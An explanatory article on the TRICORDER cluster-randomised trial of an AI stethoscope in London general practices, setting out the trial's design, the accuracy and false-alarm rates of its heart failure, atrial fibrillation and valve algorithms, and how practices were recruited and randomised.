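# The Lancet AI stethoscope trial of January 2026 (TRICORDER): design and detection results

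## Why three heart conditions are found late, and what the trial asked

TRICORDER was a randomised trial of an AI stethoscope in 205 NHS general practices with about 1.55 million registered patients in total. Researchers at Imperial College London wanted to know whether general practitioners (GPs) would find more heart failure, and find it before patients reached hospital, if they had a digital stethoscope that sends its recordings to algorithms for heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valvular heart disease. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reported that after twelve months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses did not differ between the 96 practices that received the stethoscopes and the 109 that continued usual care (rate ratio 0.94). The researchers also compared patients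 examined with the device with similar patients in the control practices, and found that all three conditions were detected more often in the examined patients. News coverage put the increases at 2.33 times for heart failure, 3.45 for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 for valve disease, but these figures do not appear in the paper's abstract. Because clinicians chose whom to examine, this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one.

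### The three conditions

In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. Fluid backs up into the lungs and legs, so patients become breathless, tire easily and notice swollen ankles. Cardiologists classify patients by ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber) that each beat pushes out. An ejection fraction of 40% or less counts as reduced, and this form has the strongest treatment. Since 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, has told clinicians to offer these patients four medicines together. For patients with a preserved ejection fraction, it asks clinicians only to consider two. The stethoscope's heart failure algorithm is designed to detect the reduced form.

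Most of the evidence that early diagnosis saves lives comes from comparing patients by where they were diagnosed. In *Health inequalities and trends in heart failure diagnosis in primary care*, Lawson, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 412,173 people in England with newly diagnosed heart failure. In 2015–19, 5.5% of patients died within a year if they had gone to their GP with symptoms, had at least one test or referral there, and been diagnosed outside hospital. The figure was 33.0% for patients diagnosed in an unplanned hospital admission, after taking diuretics (drugs that clear excess fluid) and with no test or referral on their GP record.

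That gap overstates what earlier diagnosis could achieve, because people admitted to hospital are already very ill. Bachtiger, Kelshiker and colleagues (2023), in *Survival and health economic outcomes in heart failure diagnosed at hospital admission*, tried to allow for this in North West London. They paired 8,582 patients from each route who were similar in age, deprivation, other illnesses and past healthcare costs. Over the first two years, patients diagnosed in the community died at 0.78 times the rate of the others. Over six years the ratio was 0.96, which is hard to distinguish from no difference. The pairing did not account for the severity of the heart failure. Survival was also counted from diagnosis, so diagnosing patients earlier makes the community route look better even if treatment changes nothing. Early diagnosis probably helps, but the size of the benefit is much less certain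 than the raw death rates suggest.

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting in rhythm. Blood can pool there and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants lower that risk, but people must first know they have the condition, and many feel nothing or have episodes that come and go. Atrial fibrillation often accompanies heart failure, and 39% of Lawson and colleagues' patients already had it when their heart failure was diagnosed. In the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the cost of atrial fibrillation to late diagnosis, but acknowledge that the evidence on whether screening prevents strokes and deaths is mixed.

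Valvular heart disease affects one or more of the four valves that keep blood moving in one direction. A valve may stiffen and narrow, or fail to close and leak. Either fault makes the flow turbulent, which a clinician may hear through a stethoscope as a murmur. A murmur alone does not confirm valve disease, and the main test is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Heart Valve Disease*. If the disease is found early, surgeons and cardiologists can repair or replace the valve before the heart's extra work damages its muscle, which can lead to heart failure.

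### From the GP's suspicion to a diagnosis

NHS patients mostly reach a heart specialist through their GP, so a heart failure diagnosis normally begins with a GP suspecting it. This is difficult because breathlessness, tiredness and swollen ankles are common in older people and have many causes, including lung disease.

A GP who suspects heart failure orders a blood test for NT-proBNP, a natriuretic peptide that the heart releases when its walls are under strain. Under NICE's thresholds, a patient with a level above 2,000 nanograms per litre should have an echocardiogram and a specialist assessment within two weeks, and a patient with a level between 400 and 2,000 should have them within six weeks. Below 400, heart failure is less likely and the GP should look for another explanation. The test is better at ruling out heart failure than at confirming it, because kidney disease, lung disease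 and sepsis can also raise the level. Obesity and several common heart drugs can lower it, so a low result may be falsely reassuring. Taylor, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Age‐adjusted natriuretic peptide thresholds for a diagnosis of heart failure*, found that of 155,347 people in England who had the test, 9.4% were diagnosed with heart failure within six months.

The next step is an echocardiogram. According to NHS England's *NHS Diagnostic Waiting Times and Activity Data* (2026), 164,213 people in England were waiting for one, for any reason, at the end of June 2026. Of these, 27.7% had waited six weeks or more, compared with 30.0% a year earlier and a national standard of 1%.

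Last, a specialist team weighs the scan, the blood result and the symptoms. Under NICE's guideline, the team's lead physician, usually a consultant cardiologist, makes the diagnosis. Hospitals arrange this differently. At Wolverhampton, according to *The implementation of a Cardiac Scientist Led Heart Failure diagnosis clinic*, urgent patients have the scan and see the consultant in one visit. Less urgent patients have the scan first, and a consultant reviews it remotely afterwards. This route involves several handovers, each of which can add time.

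An AI stethoscope is used at the start of this sequence. It can prompt a GP to suspect heart failure, but the remaining steps must still happen before a diagnosis is entered in the patient's record.

### How many patients are found late

Kelshiker and colleagues justified the trial in their protocol by stating that doctors make 70–80% of new heart failure diagnoses only after an emergency hospital admission. Anderson, in *Raising the Bar* (September 2025), repeated this long-standing figure as "nearly 80%" for the United Kingdom. More recent work does not support it, at least for emergency admissions. Jerjes, El-Osta and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Signals and Diagnostic Pathways Before Incident Heart Failure*, reviewed studies of what happens to patients before diagnosis, whose estimates vary widely depending on what each team counted.

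| Patients | What counted as a hospital diagnosis | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2010–13 | First record of heart failure is in hospital | 79.2% | Jerjes and colleagues |
| North West London, 2015–20 | Any admission, planned or emergency | 68.2% | Bachtiger and colleagues |
| Tayside, Scotland | Inpatient diagnosis | 51.3% | Jerjes and colleagues |
| England, 2015–19 | Unplanned admission | 46.8% | Lawson and colleagues |
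| England, 2020 | Unplanned admission | 51.8% | Lawson and colleagues |

The differences in the table reflect how diagnoses were counted, not improvement since 2010. Lawson and colleagues' figure for 2011, a year within the period of the 79% estimate, is 48.0%. They suggest that gaps in the older GP records inflated the earlier figure, and they classed planned admissions as outpatient diagnoses. The North West London figure, from an earlier study by the trial team, includes planned admissions, and heart failure was the main diagnosis on the discharge record in only a fifth of its hospital cases. About half is the better estimate for emergency diagnosis in England. That is still a great many people, and the share was rising before 2011, from 26.4% in 2001.

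The protocol also reports that only 10% of patients complete the NICE pathway on time. Bachtiger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on TRICORDER, had put the figure at 4% two years earlier. Kim, Hayhoe and colleagues (2019), in *Route to heart failure diagnosis in English primary care*, found that 976 of 13,897 patients (7%) followed the recommended route in 2010–13, though this measures whether patients took the right steps and gives little information about speed. By any of these figures, at least nine in ten patients leave the pathway or complete it late.

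Taylor and colleagues' data, which run to 2018, look less bleak. The median time from blood test to diagnosis was 26 days, although 37.9% of patients waited six weeks or more, and only about 45% of those with a result above 2,000 were diagnosed within two weeks. These figures cover only people diagnosed within six months of the blood test, so they leave out the slowest cases and everyone whose GP never ordered the test.

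The second of those omissions is the larger problem. Lawson and colleagues identified 80,824 patients from 2015–19 whose GP records showed symptoms or diuretic prescriptions in the five years before their diagnosis. In the six months before diagnosis, 12.5% had the NT-proBNP test, 19.8% had an echocardiogram on their GP record and 34.4% saw a specialist or had a referral to one. The GP record showed none of the three for 52.3%. Jerjes and colleagues caution against calling all of this missed diagnosis, since breathlessness recorded three years earlier may have come from a chest infection. Even so, GPs seem not to have suspected heart failure in many patients when they might have, and a better stethoscope could plausibly help at that point.

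### The trial's question and its statistical terms

The researchers had already tested whether the algorithms could recognise disease. TRICORDER tested whether putting AI stethoscopes in a practice's consulting rooms, for clinicians to use as they saw fit, led to more heart failure diagnoses among its patients, and whether more of those diagnoses were made in the community instead of through a hospital admission. New diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease were secondary outcomes.

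TRICORDER was a cluster-randomised trial, which allocates whole groups, here general practices, instead of individual patients. The researchers chose the practice as the unit because the NHS organises its clinical, financial and data arrangements at that level. This design also means that no GP has to ignore a device on the desk for every second patient. It loses some precision, because patients of one practice share doctors and a neighbourhood, so 1.55 million people in 205 practices provide less information than the same number randomised individually.

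The main result is an incidence rate ratio, the rate of new diagnoses in one group divided by the rate in the other. If one group has 24 new diagnoses per 10,000 patients in a year and the other has 20, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

Chance affects any such ratio, and a 95% confidence interval shows how large that effect might be. The interval is calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Bachtiger and colleagues' two-year ratio of death rates was 0.78, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.84. The whole interval is below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Their six-year ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.02, which includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. TRICORDER's interval for heart failure, 0.86 to 1.02, also includes 1.

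An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as randomised, whether or not each patient was examined with the device. A per-protocol analysis normally includes only participants who received the treatment as planned. In TRICORDER, it compares patients examined with the AI stethoscope to similar patients in control practices.

An invented example shows how the two analyses can give different results. Two groups of 10,000 patients each include 1,000 people who are breathless. In an ordinary year, 50 of the breathless patients and 10 of the others in each group are diagnosed with heart failure, 60 in all. GPs in one group are then given a device that has no effect. They use it on 200 patients, all of them breathless, and 10 of these are diagnosed, as they would have been without it. By intention to treat, the result is 60 diagnoses against 60, a ratio of 1. But the examined patients have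 a rate of 50 per 1,000, while control patients picked without regard to symptoms have a rate of 6 per 1,000, so the useless device appears to multiply detection by about eight. This is confounding, which occurs when the compared groups differ in something that itself affects the outcome, here breathlessness. If the researchers had picked breathless control patients, this ratio would also have been 1.

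Suppose instead that the device works and doubles the diagnoses among those 200 patients from 10 to 20. A fair comparison with breathless control patients gives a ratio of 2. The intention-to-treat analysis also includes the 9,800 patients on whom nobody used the device, so it compares 70 diagnoses with 60. This lowers the ratio to 1.17, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.83 to 1.65. Because that interval includes 1, the analysis can't distinguish the device's real effect from no effect.

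## What the stethoscope records and how accurate its algorithms are

TRICORDER used the Eko DUO, an AI stethoscope made by the Californian company Eko Health. It works as an ordinary stethoscope, but the side that touches the patient also has a microphone that records heart sounds and two electrodes that record a single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG). A single-lead ECG traces the heart's electrical activity from one angle, while a standard hospital ECG gives twelve such views.

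### One examination

The clinician holds the device for 15 seconds at the upper left edge of the breastbone, where doctors listen to the pulmonary valve. The device sends the recording by Bluetooth to an app on the clinician's phone, which forwards it to algorithms on remote servers. Neither the phone nor the stethoscope stores the recording. The algorithms return separate yes-or-no results for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. The trial team gave practices training and a local guideline on acting on the results.

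The algorithms are neural networks, programs that learn patterns from labelled examples. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley wrote in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that they are an older type of program than chatbots such as ChatGPT, and more predictable and consistent.

*Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* (Guo, Pressman and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version of the heart failure algorithm. Software first checks the quality of the recording. If the ECG is poor, the clinician gets no result. If only the heart sound is poor, the algorithm uses the ECG alone. If both are adequate, three networks each estimate the probability of a low ejection fraction, one from the ECG, one from the sound and one from both. The software averages the three estimates and reports "low" if the average reaches a fixed threshold. The ECG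 network was first trained on 44,959 hospital ECGs, each paired with an echocardiogram, from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Eko then refined it, and trained the other two networks, on 18,999 stethoscope recordings from 1,852 people. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot readily identify which features of a recording produce a positive result.

In the UK, the stethoscope and its algorithms are marked as Class IIa medical devices, so clinicians may use them in ordinary care for their stated purpose. In the United States, the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows that the agency cleared the heart failure algorithm on 28 March 2024, five months after the trial began randomising practices. A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA judged the product substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case another company's ECG algorithm. According to AJMC's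 *FDA Approves First AI Tool for Earlier Heart Failure Detection*, Eko's algorithms for atrial fibrillation and murmurs already had clearance.

### What each algorithm can and cannot find

The heart failure algorithm is designed to detect weak pumping, measured as a reduced ejection fraction. About half of heart failure patients have an ejection fraction of 40% or less, according to Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022) in *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*. If GPs examined every patient with undiagnosed heart failure, and the algorithm caught 78% of those with a reduced ejection fraction, roughly its sensitivity in the US study below, it would correctly flag only about 39% of all the heart failure patients. TRICORDER's main outcome counted heart failure of every type, so even if GPs had used the device perfectly, many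 of the cases would have been of a type the algorithm isn't designed to detect.

In Guo and colleagues' study, the algorithm flagged 131 of the 264 patients with usable recordings whose ejection fraction was just above the cut-off, at 41% to 49%. These counted as errors, though a cardiologist would often want to investigate such patients. A positive result for atrial fibrillation or a murmur might also lead to a scan that reveals another type of heart failure. But a negative heart failure result in a breathless patient does little to rule out heart failure with a preserved ejection fraction.

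The atrial fibrillation algorithm analyses the heart rhythm during the 15-second recording, so it cannot detect intermittent atrial fibrillation unless an episode occurs in that time. The valve disease algorithm checks for a murmur, but some diseased valves produce no audible murmur.

### Accuracy for reduced ejection fraction

Four terms describe how accurate such a test is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

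Lowering the threshold for a positive result raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Researchers therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which covers every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Bachtiger and colleagues, who later ran TRICORDER with others at Imperial, tested an early version of the algorithm in 2021. They recruited 1,050 adults who were having echocardiograms at seven NHS sites in London and compared the algorithm's results with the scans. This version used only the ECG. Operators recorded at four places on the chest and one in the patient's hands. The pulmonary position gave usable recordings most often (93% of patients) and had the best accuracy, with an AUC of 0.85, so the trial used it. At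 that position, the algorithm flagged 84 of 99 patients with a reduced ejection fraction. It also flagged 268 of the 880 others, so only 84 of its 352 positive results were correct.

The team chose the threshold behind those figures using the same patients they then tested it on, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is. However, they were independent of both Eko and the Mayo group that built the algorithm. They found that adding the handheld recording raised specificity from 69.5% to 79.9% but lowered sensitivity by about two percentage points. The TRICORDER protocol used only a single 15-second recording.

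Guo and colleagues tested the newer version, which also uses heart sound, on 2,960 adults at four US health networks. All had an echocardiogram within a week of the recording, and 210 of them (7.1%) had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The AUC was again 0.85. Sensitivity was 77.5% (95% confidence interval 70.7 to 83.4) and specificity was 78.3% (76.7 to 79.9). The developers had set the threshold beforehand using separate recordings, so this was a stricter test than the London one. But Eko employees who held shares in the company developed the algorithm, helped analyze the data and helped draft the paper.

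The FDA's summary of its review, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a validation in 3,456 people with similar results.

| Study | Patients | With ejection fraction of 40% or less | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachtiger and colleagues, London | 1,050 | 10% | 84.8% | 69.5% | 24% |
| Guo and colleagues, US | 2,960 | 7.1% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 20.3% |
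| FDA validation, from Innolitics | 3,456 | 9.9% | 74.7% | 77.5% | 25.7% |

The three studies agree closely enough to show that the algorithm is a moderately good test, much better at ruling out a low ejection fraction than at confirming one. In the US study, 98.0% of negative results were right, which is less impressive given that 92.9% of the patients had an ejection fraction above 40% to begin with. The algorithm does add something to what a GP could work out from the patient's notes. A model using just age, sex, body mass index and whether the patient had a pacemaker reached an AUC of only 0.71.

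Several details of the US study suggest that accuracy could differ in a GP's consulting room. The main figures exclude the 9.3% of patients whose recordings were unusable. The published percentages imply that 32 of the 210 patients with a reduced ejection fraction got no result. If these count as missed, the algorithm found 138 of 210, and its sensitivity falls from 77.5% to 66%. The researchers used only one recording per patient, but a GP can repeat a failed one, so sensitivity in practice is probably between those two figures.

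Of the 543 people whom the algorithm wrongly flagged, 342 had atrial fibrillation, a pacemaker or a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Specificity was 41% in patients with pacemakers and 71% in those over 70, compared with 87% in those aged 31 to 50. Heart failure mostly affects older people, so false alarms are more common in the patients a GP has most reason to examine.

Finally, 116 of the 210 patients with a reduced ejection fraction already had a diagnosis of heart muscle disease, a category that included heart failure. In TRICORDER, the stethoscope was used to find undiagnosed patients, whose disease may be milder and harder to detect in the recording. If so, sensitivity would be lower.

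HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reported that in DAMSUN-HF, a study in Africa, the Eko algorithm had a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 76% and a negative predictive value of 94%. Those three figures can all hold only if roughly six in ten of the patients had a reduced ejection fraction. Patients who visit an NHS GP are a very different group, so the 97% is a poor guide to what GPs in London or Wales could expect.

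### Accuracy for valve disease and atrial fibrillation

A week after *The Lancet* published TRICORDER, a US study compared an AI stethoscope with a conventional one for detecting valve disease. *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026) reported on 357 patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. Primary care clinicians listened to each patient with a conventional stethoscope, then study coordinators recorded them with a digital stethoscope and the algorithm analysed the sound. The AI method had higher sensitivity (92.3% against 46.2%) but lower specificity (86.9% against 95.6%).

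Those sensitivities are based on only 13 patients who had the disease by the study's definition. The algorithm found 12 of them, and the clinicians found 6. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 64% to nearly 100% for the algorithm and about 19% to 75% for the clinicians. The specificities correspond to about 45 false alarms with AI and 15 without, so the algorithm found 6 more cases but raised about 30 more false alarms. Its positive results were correct slightly less often (12 of 57, against 6 of 21 for the clinicians). That trade-off may well be worthwhile for a treatable disease, but the description "twice as good" omits the additional false alarms.

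The definition of a case also favoured the algorithm, because it required both an abnormal echocardiogram and an audible murmur, so patients with silent valve disease did not count as missed. In Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation added that the clinicians never used the digital device themselves, and that several authors were current or former employees of the company that developed it. The senior author, Rosalie McDonough, is one of them, and Guo and colleagues' paper lists her as an Eko employee with shares in the company.

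Valve conditions differ in how much noise they make, which matters for algorithms that listen for murmurs. McDonald, Gales and colleagues (2026) compared earlier murmur algorithms with echocardiogram results in *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening*. One algorithm, from a 2021 study that the TRICORDER protocol cites, detected 93% of patients with at least moderate-to-severe aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve that usually causes a loud murmur. It detected only 66% of patients with mitral regurgitation (blood leaking backwards through a valve) of the same severity. A 2026 review, *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reports that Eko's murmur software had a sensitivity of only 39% for valve disease, with a specificity of 82%. Differences in what counted as a case may explain much of the gap between 39% and 92%.

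Recording only at the pulmonary position may also have limited the trial's detection of valve disease. The London researchers chose that position because it gave the best results for ejection fraction using the ECG alone. McDonald and colleagues, who include several members of the TRICORDER team, built a different algorithm that learned from echocardiograms instead of murmurs, and tested it on recordings from four positions. It detected 93% of significant aortic stenosis and 84% of significant mitral regurgitation using all four positions, but 68% and 60% using the pulmonary position alone. Eko's algorithm might lose less, but a single recording at a position chosen for its ejection fraction results is unlikely to be the best way to find a murmur.

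GPs using ordinary stethoscopes detect significant valve disease with a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 69%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*. An algorithm could therefore miss many cases and still improve on usual care.

There is less evidence for the atrial fibrillation algorithm. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues describe all three algorithms as consistently accurate in outside studies, but the paper they cite is about murmurs. Atrial fibrillation is easier to detect than a weakly pumping heart, since the irregular rhythm is visible on an ECG. Lumley points out that atrial fibrillation, the most common serious rhythm disturbance, is also obvious from the pulse, so an AI stethoscope has to detect it better than a clinician taking the patient's pulse by hand.

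### How false alarms grow when fewer patients are ill

A test's predictive value depends on its sensitivity and specificity and on prevalence, the share of examined patients who have the condition. The table applies the US study's sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people, first at that study's prevalence of 7.1% and then at 2%, the protocol's figure for heart failure among adults.

| | Prevalence 7.1% | Prevalence 2% |
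|---|---|---|
| Have a reduced ejection fraction | 710 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (77.5%) | 550 | 155 |
| Missed | 160 | 45 |
| Do not have it | 9,290 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly flagged (21.7%) | 2,016 | 2,127 |
| All positive results | 2,566 | 2,282 |
| Positive predictive value | 21% | 7% |
| Share of positive results that are false alarms | 79% | 93% |

The number of false alarms barely changes between the columns, because nearly everyone is healthy in both. The number of true cases falls by almost three-quarters. At 2%, a GP would therefore send about fourteen patients for further tests for every one who turned out to have a reduced ejection fraction, or about fifteen including that one. (The US study's own predictive value, 20.3%, is slightly below the table's 21% because more of the ill patients had unusable recordings.)

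Even 2% is probably too high for routine checks on all adults, because that figure covers every type of heart failure and includes people who already have a diagnosis. At 1% prevalence, fewer than 4% of positive results would be correct. That share would be higher in a younger, healthier population, since the algorithm makes fewer mistakes in younger people. With the 87% specificity from the US patients aged 31 to 50, the share of positive results that are correct at 2% prevalence rises from 7% to 11%.

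Some false positives may be early warnings of a low ejection fraction. Bachtiger and colleagues cite a Mayo Clinic study of the original algorithm, which used twelve-lead ECGs. In that study, patients with a positive result but a satisfactory scan were four times as likely as others to develop a low ejection fraction later. Nobody has shown that this holds for a 15-second stethoscope recording, or that following up such patients improves their health.

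### False alarms in TRICORDER

In the trial, blood tests or heart scans showed that about two-thirds of the patients whom the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it. This figure comes from press accounts. Galvin (2025), in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*, reported it when the team presented the trial in Madrid, and Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) repeated it on publication. The British Heart Foundation, one of the trial's funders, acknowledged the risk of needless anxiety and tests in a release that Fox News quoted. Imperial's statement on publication, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, by Medcalf, omitted the figure and quoted two of the researchers on how well the algorithms had performed.

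The two-thirds figure is the share of positive results that were wrong, so the positive predictive value was about one-third. It is easily mistaken for the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the condition whom the test wrongly flags. In the US study, 80% of positive results were wrong, but the false positive rate was only 21.7%. TRICORDER's false positive rate can't be calculated from the press figure alone, because that also requires the number of patients without the condition who tested negative.

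One in three positive results was correct, a higher share than in any of the three studies in the earlier table. The most likely reason is the choice of patients. If the algorithm was as accurate as in the US study, a predictive value of one-third implies that about 12% of the people examined had the condition, six times the 2% in the general adult population. This calculation is rough because the press accounts refer to heart failure in general, not to a reduced ejection fraction, and do not give the number of flagged patients who had the further tests. But it is consistent with GPs using the device when they already suspected a heart problem, which is a likely source of confounding in the comparison behind the trial's headline gains.

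According to both Galvin and Digital Health, the researchers advised clinicians to use the stethoscope only in patients with symptoms of a suspected heart problem, not for routine checks. The algorithm's US clearance is broader and covers adults at risk of heart failure, such as those with high blood pressure, diabetes or obesity. Many people with those conditions have no symptoms, and examining all of them would raise the share of false alarms towards that in the right-hand column of the table.

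## How practices were recruited, allocated and equipped

The TRICORDER team planned to recruit general practices in North West London and North Wales. North West London is urban, and its NHS integrated care system covers 2.8 million residents and about 350 practices. North Wales has large rural areas, and its health board, Betsi Cadwaladr, covers 670,000 residents and more than 50 practices. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues expected about half of these roughly 400 practices to join, and argued that the mix of urban and rural areas would make the trial's patients "uniquely representative".

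### Whether Welsh practices took part

It is unclear whether any Welsh practices joined. The abstract of the published results refers only to "UK primary care practices", and Imperial's statement on publication does not name the regions.

Documents from before and during the trial include North Wales. The Health Research Authority's *TRICORDER* record, which dates the ethics committee's approval to 20 January 2023, lists it as one of two recruitment areas. Imperial's launch announcement, O'Hare's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*, also named both areas. NHS Digital's *TRICORDER case study* still listed Betsi Cadwaladr as a partner in August 2024, after randomisation had finished.

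The evidence against Welsh participation is indirect but stronger. The researchers measured outcomes using Discover-NOW, a secure database that pools GP and hospital records for North West London. It does not hold Welsh records, so under the protocol staff in North Wales were to count diagnoses there separately. In the abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues give a single NHS database as the source of the heart failure figures and mention no separate Welsh count. Syfrah's *NCT05987670* (2023), a copy of the trial's registry entry last updated in July 2024, lists the North West London care system as the only study site.

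News reports support the same conclusion. The BBC's *AI stethoscope could detect major heart conditions in seconds* placed all 205 surgeries in west and north-west London, and mentioned Wales only as a place where the researchers hoped to introduce the device next. LBC's *AI-powered stethoscope could pick up three heart conditions ‘within seconds’*, a Press Association story, and National Health Executive's *AI-enabled stethoscope can detect heart conditions in seconds* gave similar accounts. These reports probably drew on the same press material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A later rollout to Wales also wouldn't rule out a few northern practices having already taken part.

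The published analysis therefore probably covers only London practices, though none of these sources confirms this. If so, the trial provides little evidence about rural practices, where patients may live further from a hospital and wait longer for a heart scan. The "national scale" that Medcalf described in Imperial's statement would then mean well over half the practices in one part of London.

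### Eligibility and consent

A practice could join if it cared for adults and could order the natriuretic peptide blood test and start the NICE pathway for suspected heart failure. The team excluded practices that held no face-to-face consultations. It also excluded those with poor Wi-Fi or mobile coverage in their consulting rooms, because the algorithms run on remote servers. This second exclusion left out the practices where the device was most likely to fail for technical reasons.

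Local NHS organisations approached the practices. In London, the research network of the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the main public funder of health research in England, also approached them. The researchers contacted each practice that showed interest, with up to two follow-up emails and then a phone call. The practice's leaders gave written consent, and practices could withdraw at any time.

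Because these practices volunteered, they were probably keener on research or new technology than the average practice. Practices given the device in an ordinary NHS rollout might therefore use it less than the trial's practices did. This does not bias the comparison between the trial's two groups, since both consisted of volunteers.

Patients did not sign up for the trial, and the researchers had no direct contact with them. The ethics committee agreed that individual research consent was unnecessary because the device was already approved for ordinary care. Patients consented verbally to being examined with it, as they would for any physical examination.

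### Random allocation

The researchers used an automated tool from Sealed Envelope, a London company, to assign practices to either group with equal probability. The tool concealed upcoming allocations so that nobody enrolling a practice could place a promising one in the device group. Practices learned their group by email.

The team randomised 205 practices between 30 October 2023 and 22 May 2024. The ages in the table come from Hinze's account of the *Lancet* paper, and the other figures come from the abstract or follow from it.

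| | AI stethoscope | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Practices | 96 | 109 |
| Registered patients | 701,933 | 851,242 |
| Average patients per practice | 7,312 | 7,810 |
| Average age of patients | 44.5 | 43.5 |

A 96–109 split is unremarkable under one-to-one allocation, which gives each practice an even chance of either group and does not guarantee equal totals. Tossing a fair coin for each of the 205 practices would produce a split at least this uneven about 40% of the time. The smaller group would fall below 89 practices only about one time in twenty.

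This calculation assumes that the tool allocated each practice independently. Some trials instead allocate in small blocks split equally between the two groups, which usually keeps the totals closer together. The protocol cites Sealed Envelope's "Simple randomisation service" and does not mention blocks or balancing the groups by practice size or deprivation.

The usual-care group had 149,309 more patients because it had more practices and those practices were slightly larger. The main result compares rates of diagnosis, so the difference in size does not distort it. Raw counts of diagnoses are misleading, however, because the larger group would have more of them even if the device made no difference.

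Patients in the device group were a year older on average. Heart failure mainly affects older people, so this difference would, if anything, have raised the number of diagnoses in that group. It is therefore unlikely to explain why the trial found no increase.

### What the practices received

According to the registry entry by Kelshiker and colleagues, each practice in the device group received three to six AI stethoscopes. A team member was to visit within two weeks of randomisation for a single training session. The visitor would set up the stethoscopes in the consulting rooms, install the app on each clinician's own smartphone and pair every phone with every stethoscope in the building. Clinicians then saw a demonstration of the 15-second recording and learned what to do when the signal was poor. Two summary sheets stayed on display beside each device, one on using it and one on acting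 on its results.

The second sheet summarised a local clinical guideline, which senior heart specialists and managers in both regions had approved. Kelshiker and colleagues describe it as the first regional NHS guideline for an AI tool in primary care. The guideline matters because a yes-or-no result on a phone does not show a GP which blood test to order or how urgently to refer the patient. It built on NICE's recommendations, and clinicians could depart from it.

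Practices were also due to receive feedback by email every six months, three times in all. Each report went to one nominated clinician and gave the number of patients with positive results, the share the practice had referred to a specialist and the share receiving recommended treatment. The published analysis covers twelve months, so on that schedule a practice would have had only one report early enough to change what it did during that time.

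In total, 972 clinicians used the device, or about ten per practice, so many must have shared a stethoscope. If an interim review showed a problem, the protocol said the trial's steering committee could take steps such as repeating the training, supplying newer hardware or linking the device to the practice's electronic records.

GPs in the control practices kept their ordinary stethoscopes and used their own judgement about when to suspect heart failure and start the NICE pathway. They did not receive a digital stethoscope with the algorithms switched off or a general refresher on heart failure, so the trial compared usual care with a package of device, training, guideline and feedback. If detection had risen, it would have been hard to tell how much was due to the algorithms and how much to reminding GPs about heart failure.

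### Clinicians chose whom to examine

The trial had no entry criteria for patients. The researchers gave clinicians no list of people to examine, minimum age or required symptoms, and set no target for how often to use the device. A GP could use it on every patient with a cough or not use it at all. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom might limit sustained use, but they wanted to disrupt GPs' normal work as little as possible.

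Only 96 of the trial's 205 surgeries had the AI stethoscope, and the abstract gives 12,725 as the number of examinations. Symptoms were not a condition of taking part. Many of the people examined probably had them, but only because GPs chose to examine such patients. Several news reports gave a different impression, including Digital Health, which described a trial of 12,725 patients with symptoms of heart failure across 205 surgeries.

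Random allocation made the two groups of practices similar, apart from chance differences, but it did not make the examined patients similar to the control patients the researchers later matched them with. As StatsChat points out, the headline gains depend on how good that matching was.

### Why the researchers randomised practices

The researchers allocated practices rather than individual patients, so each patient's group depended on where they were registered. At the launch, Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *AI stethoscope rolled out to GP clinics in north west London* had instead announced that more than 3 million patients would be "randomly allocated" to the device or to current care.

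Besides the administrative reasons in the protocol, there is a good scientific case for randomising practices. Most of the package acts on clinicians, not on individual patients. If the team had randomised patients, the same GP might have seen some who could have the AI examination and some who could not. After a training session on heart failure, and with a guideline on the wall, that GP might have ordered more blood tests for both groups. Detection would then have risen in both, and the difference between them would have understated the package's effect. Keeping the groups in separate practices reduces this problem, but cannot remove it entirely if clinicians move between practices or talk to one another.

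Cluster trials can be biased when staff recruit patients after learning which group their practice is in, because staff with a new device may enrol different people from staff without one. TRICORDER avoided this in its main comparison by counting diagnoses among all registered patients, whether or not they ever saw a GP.

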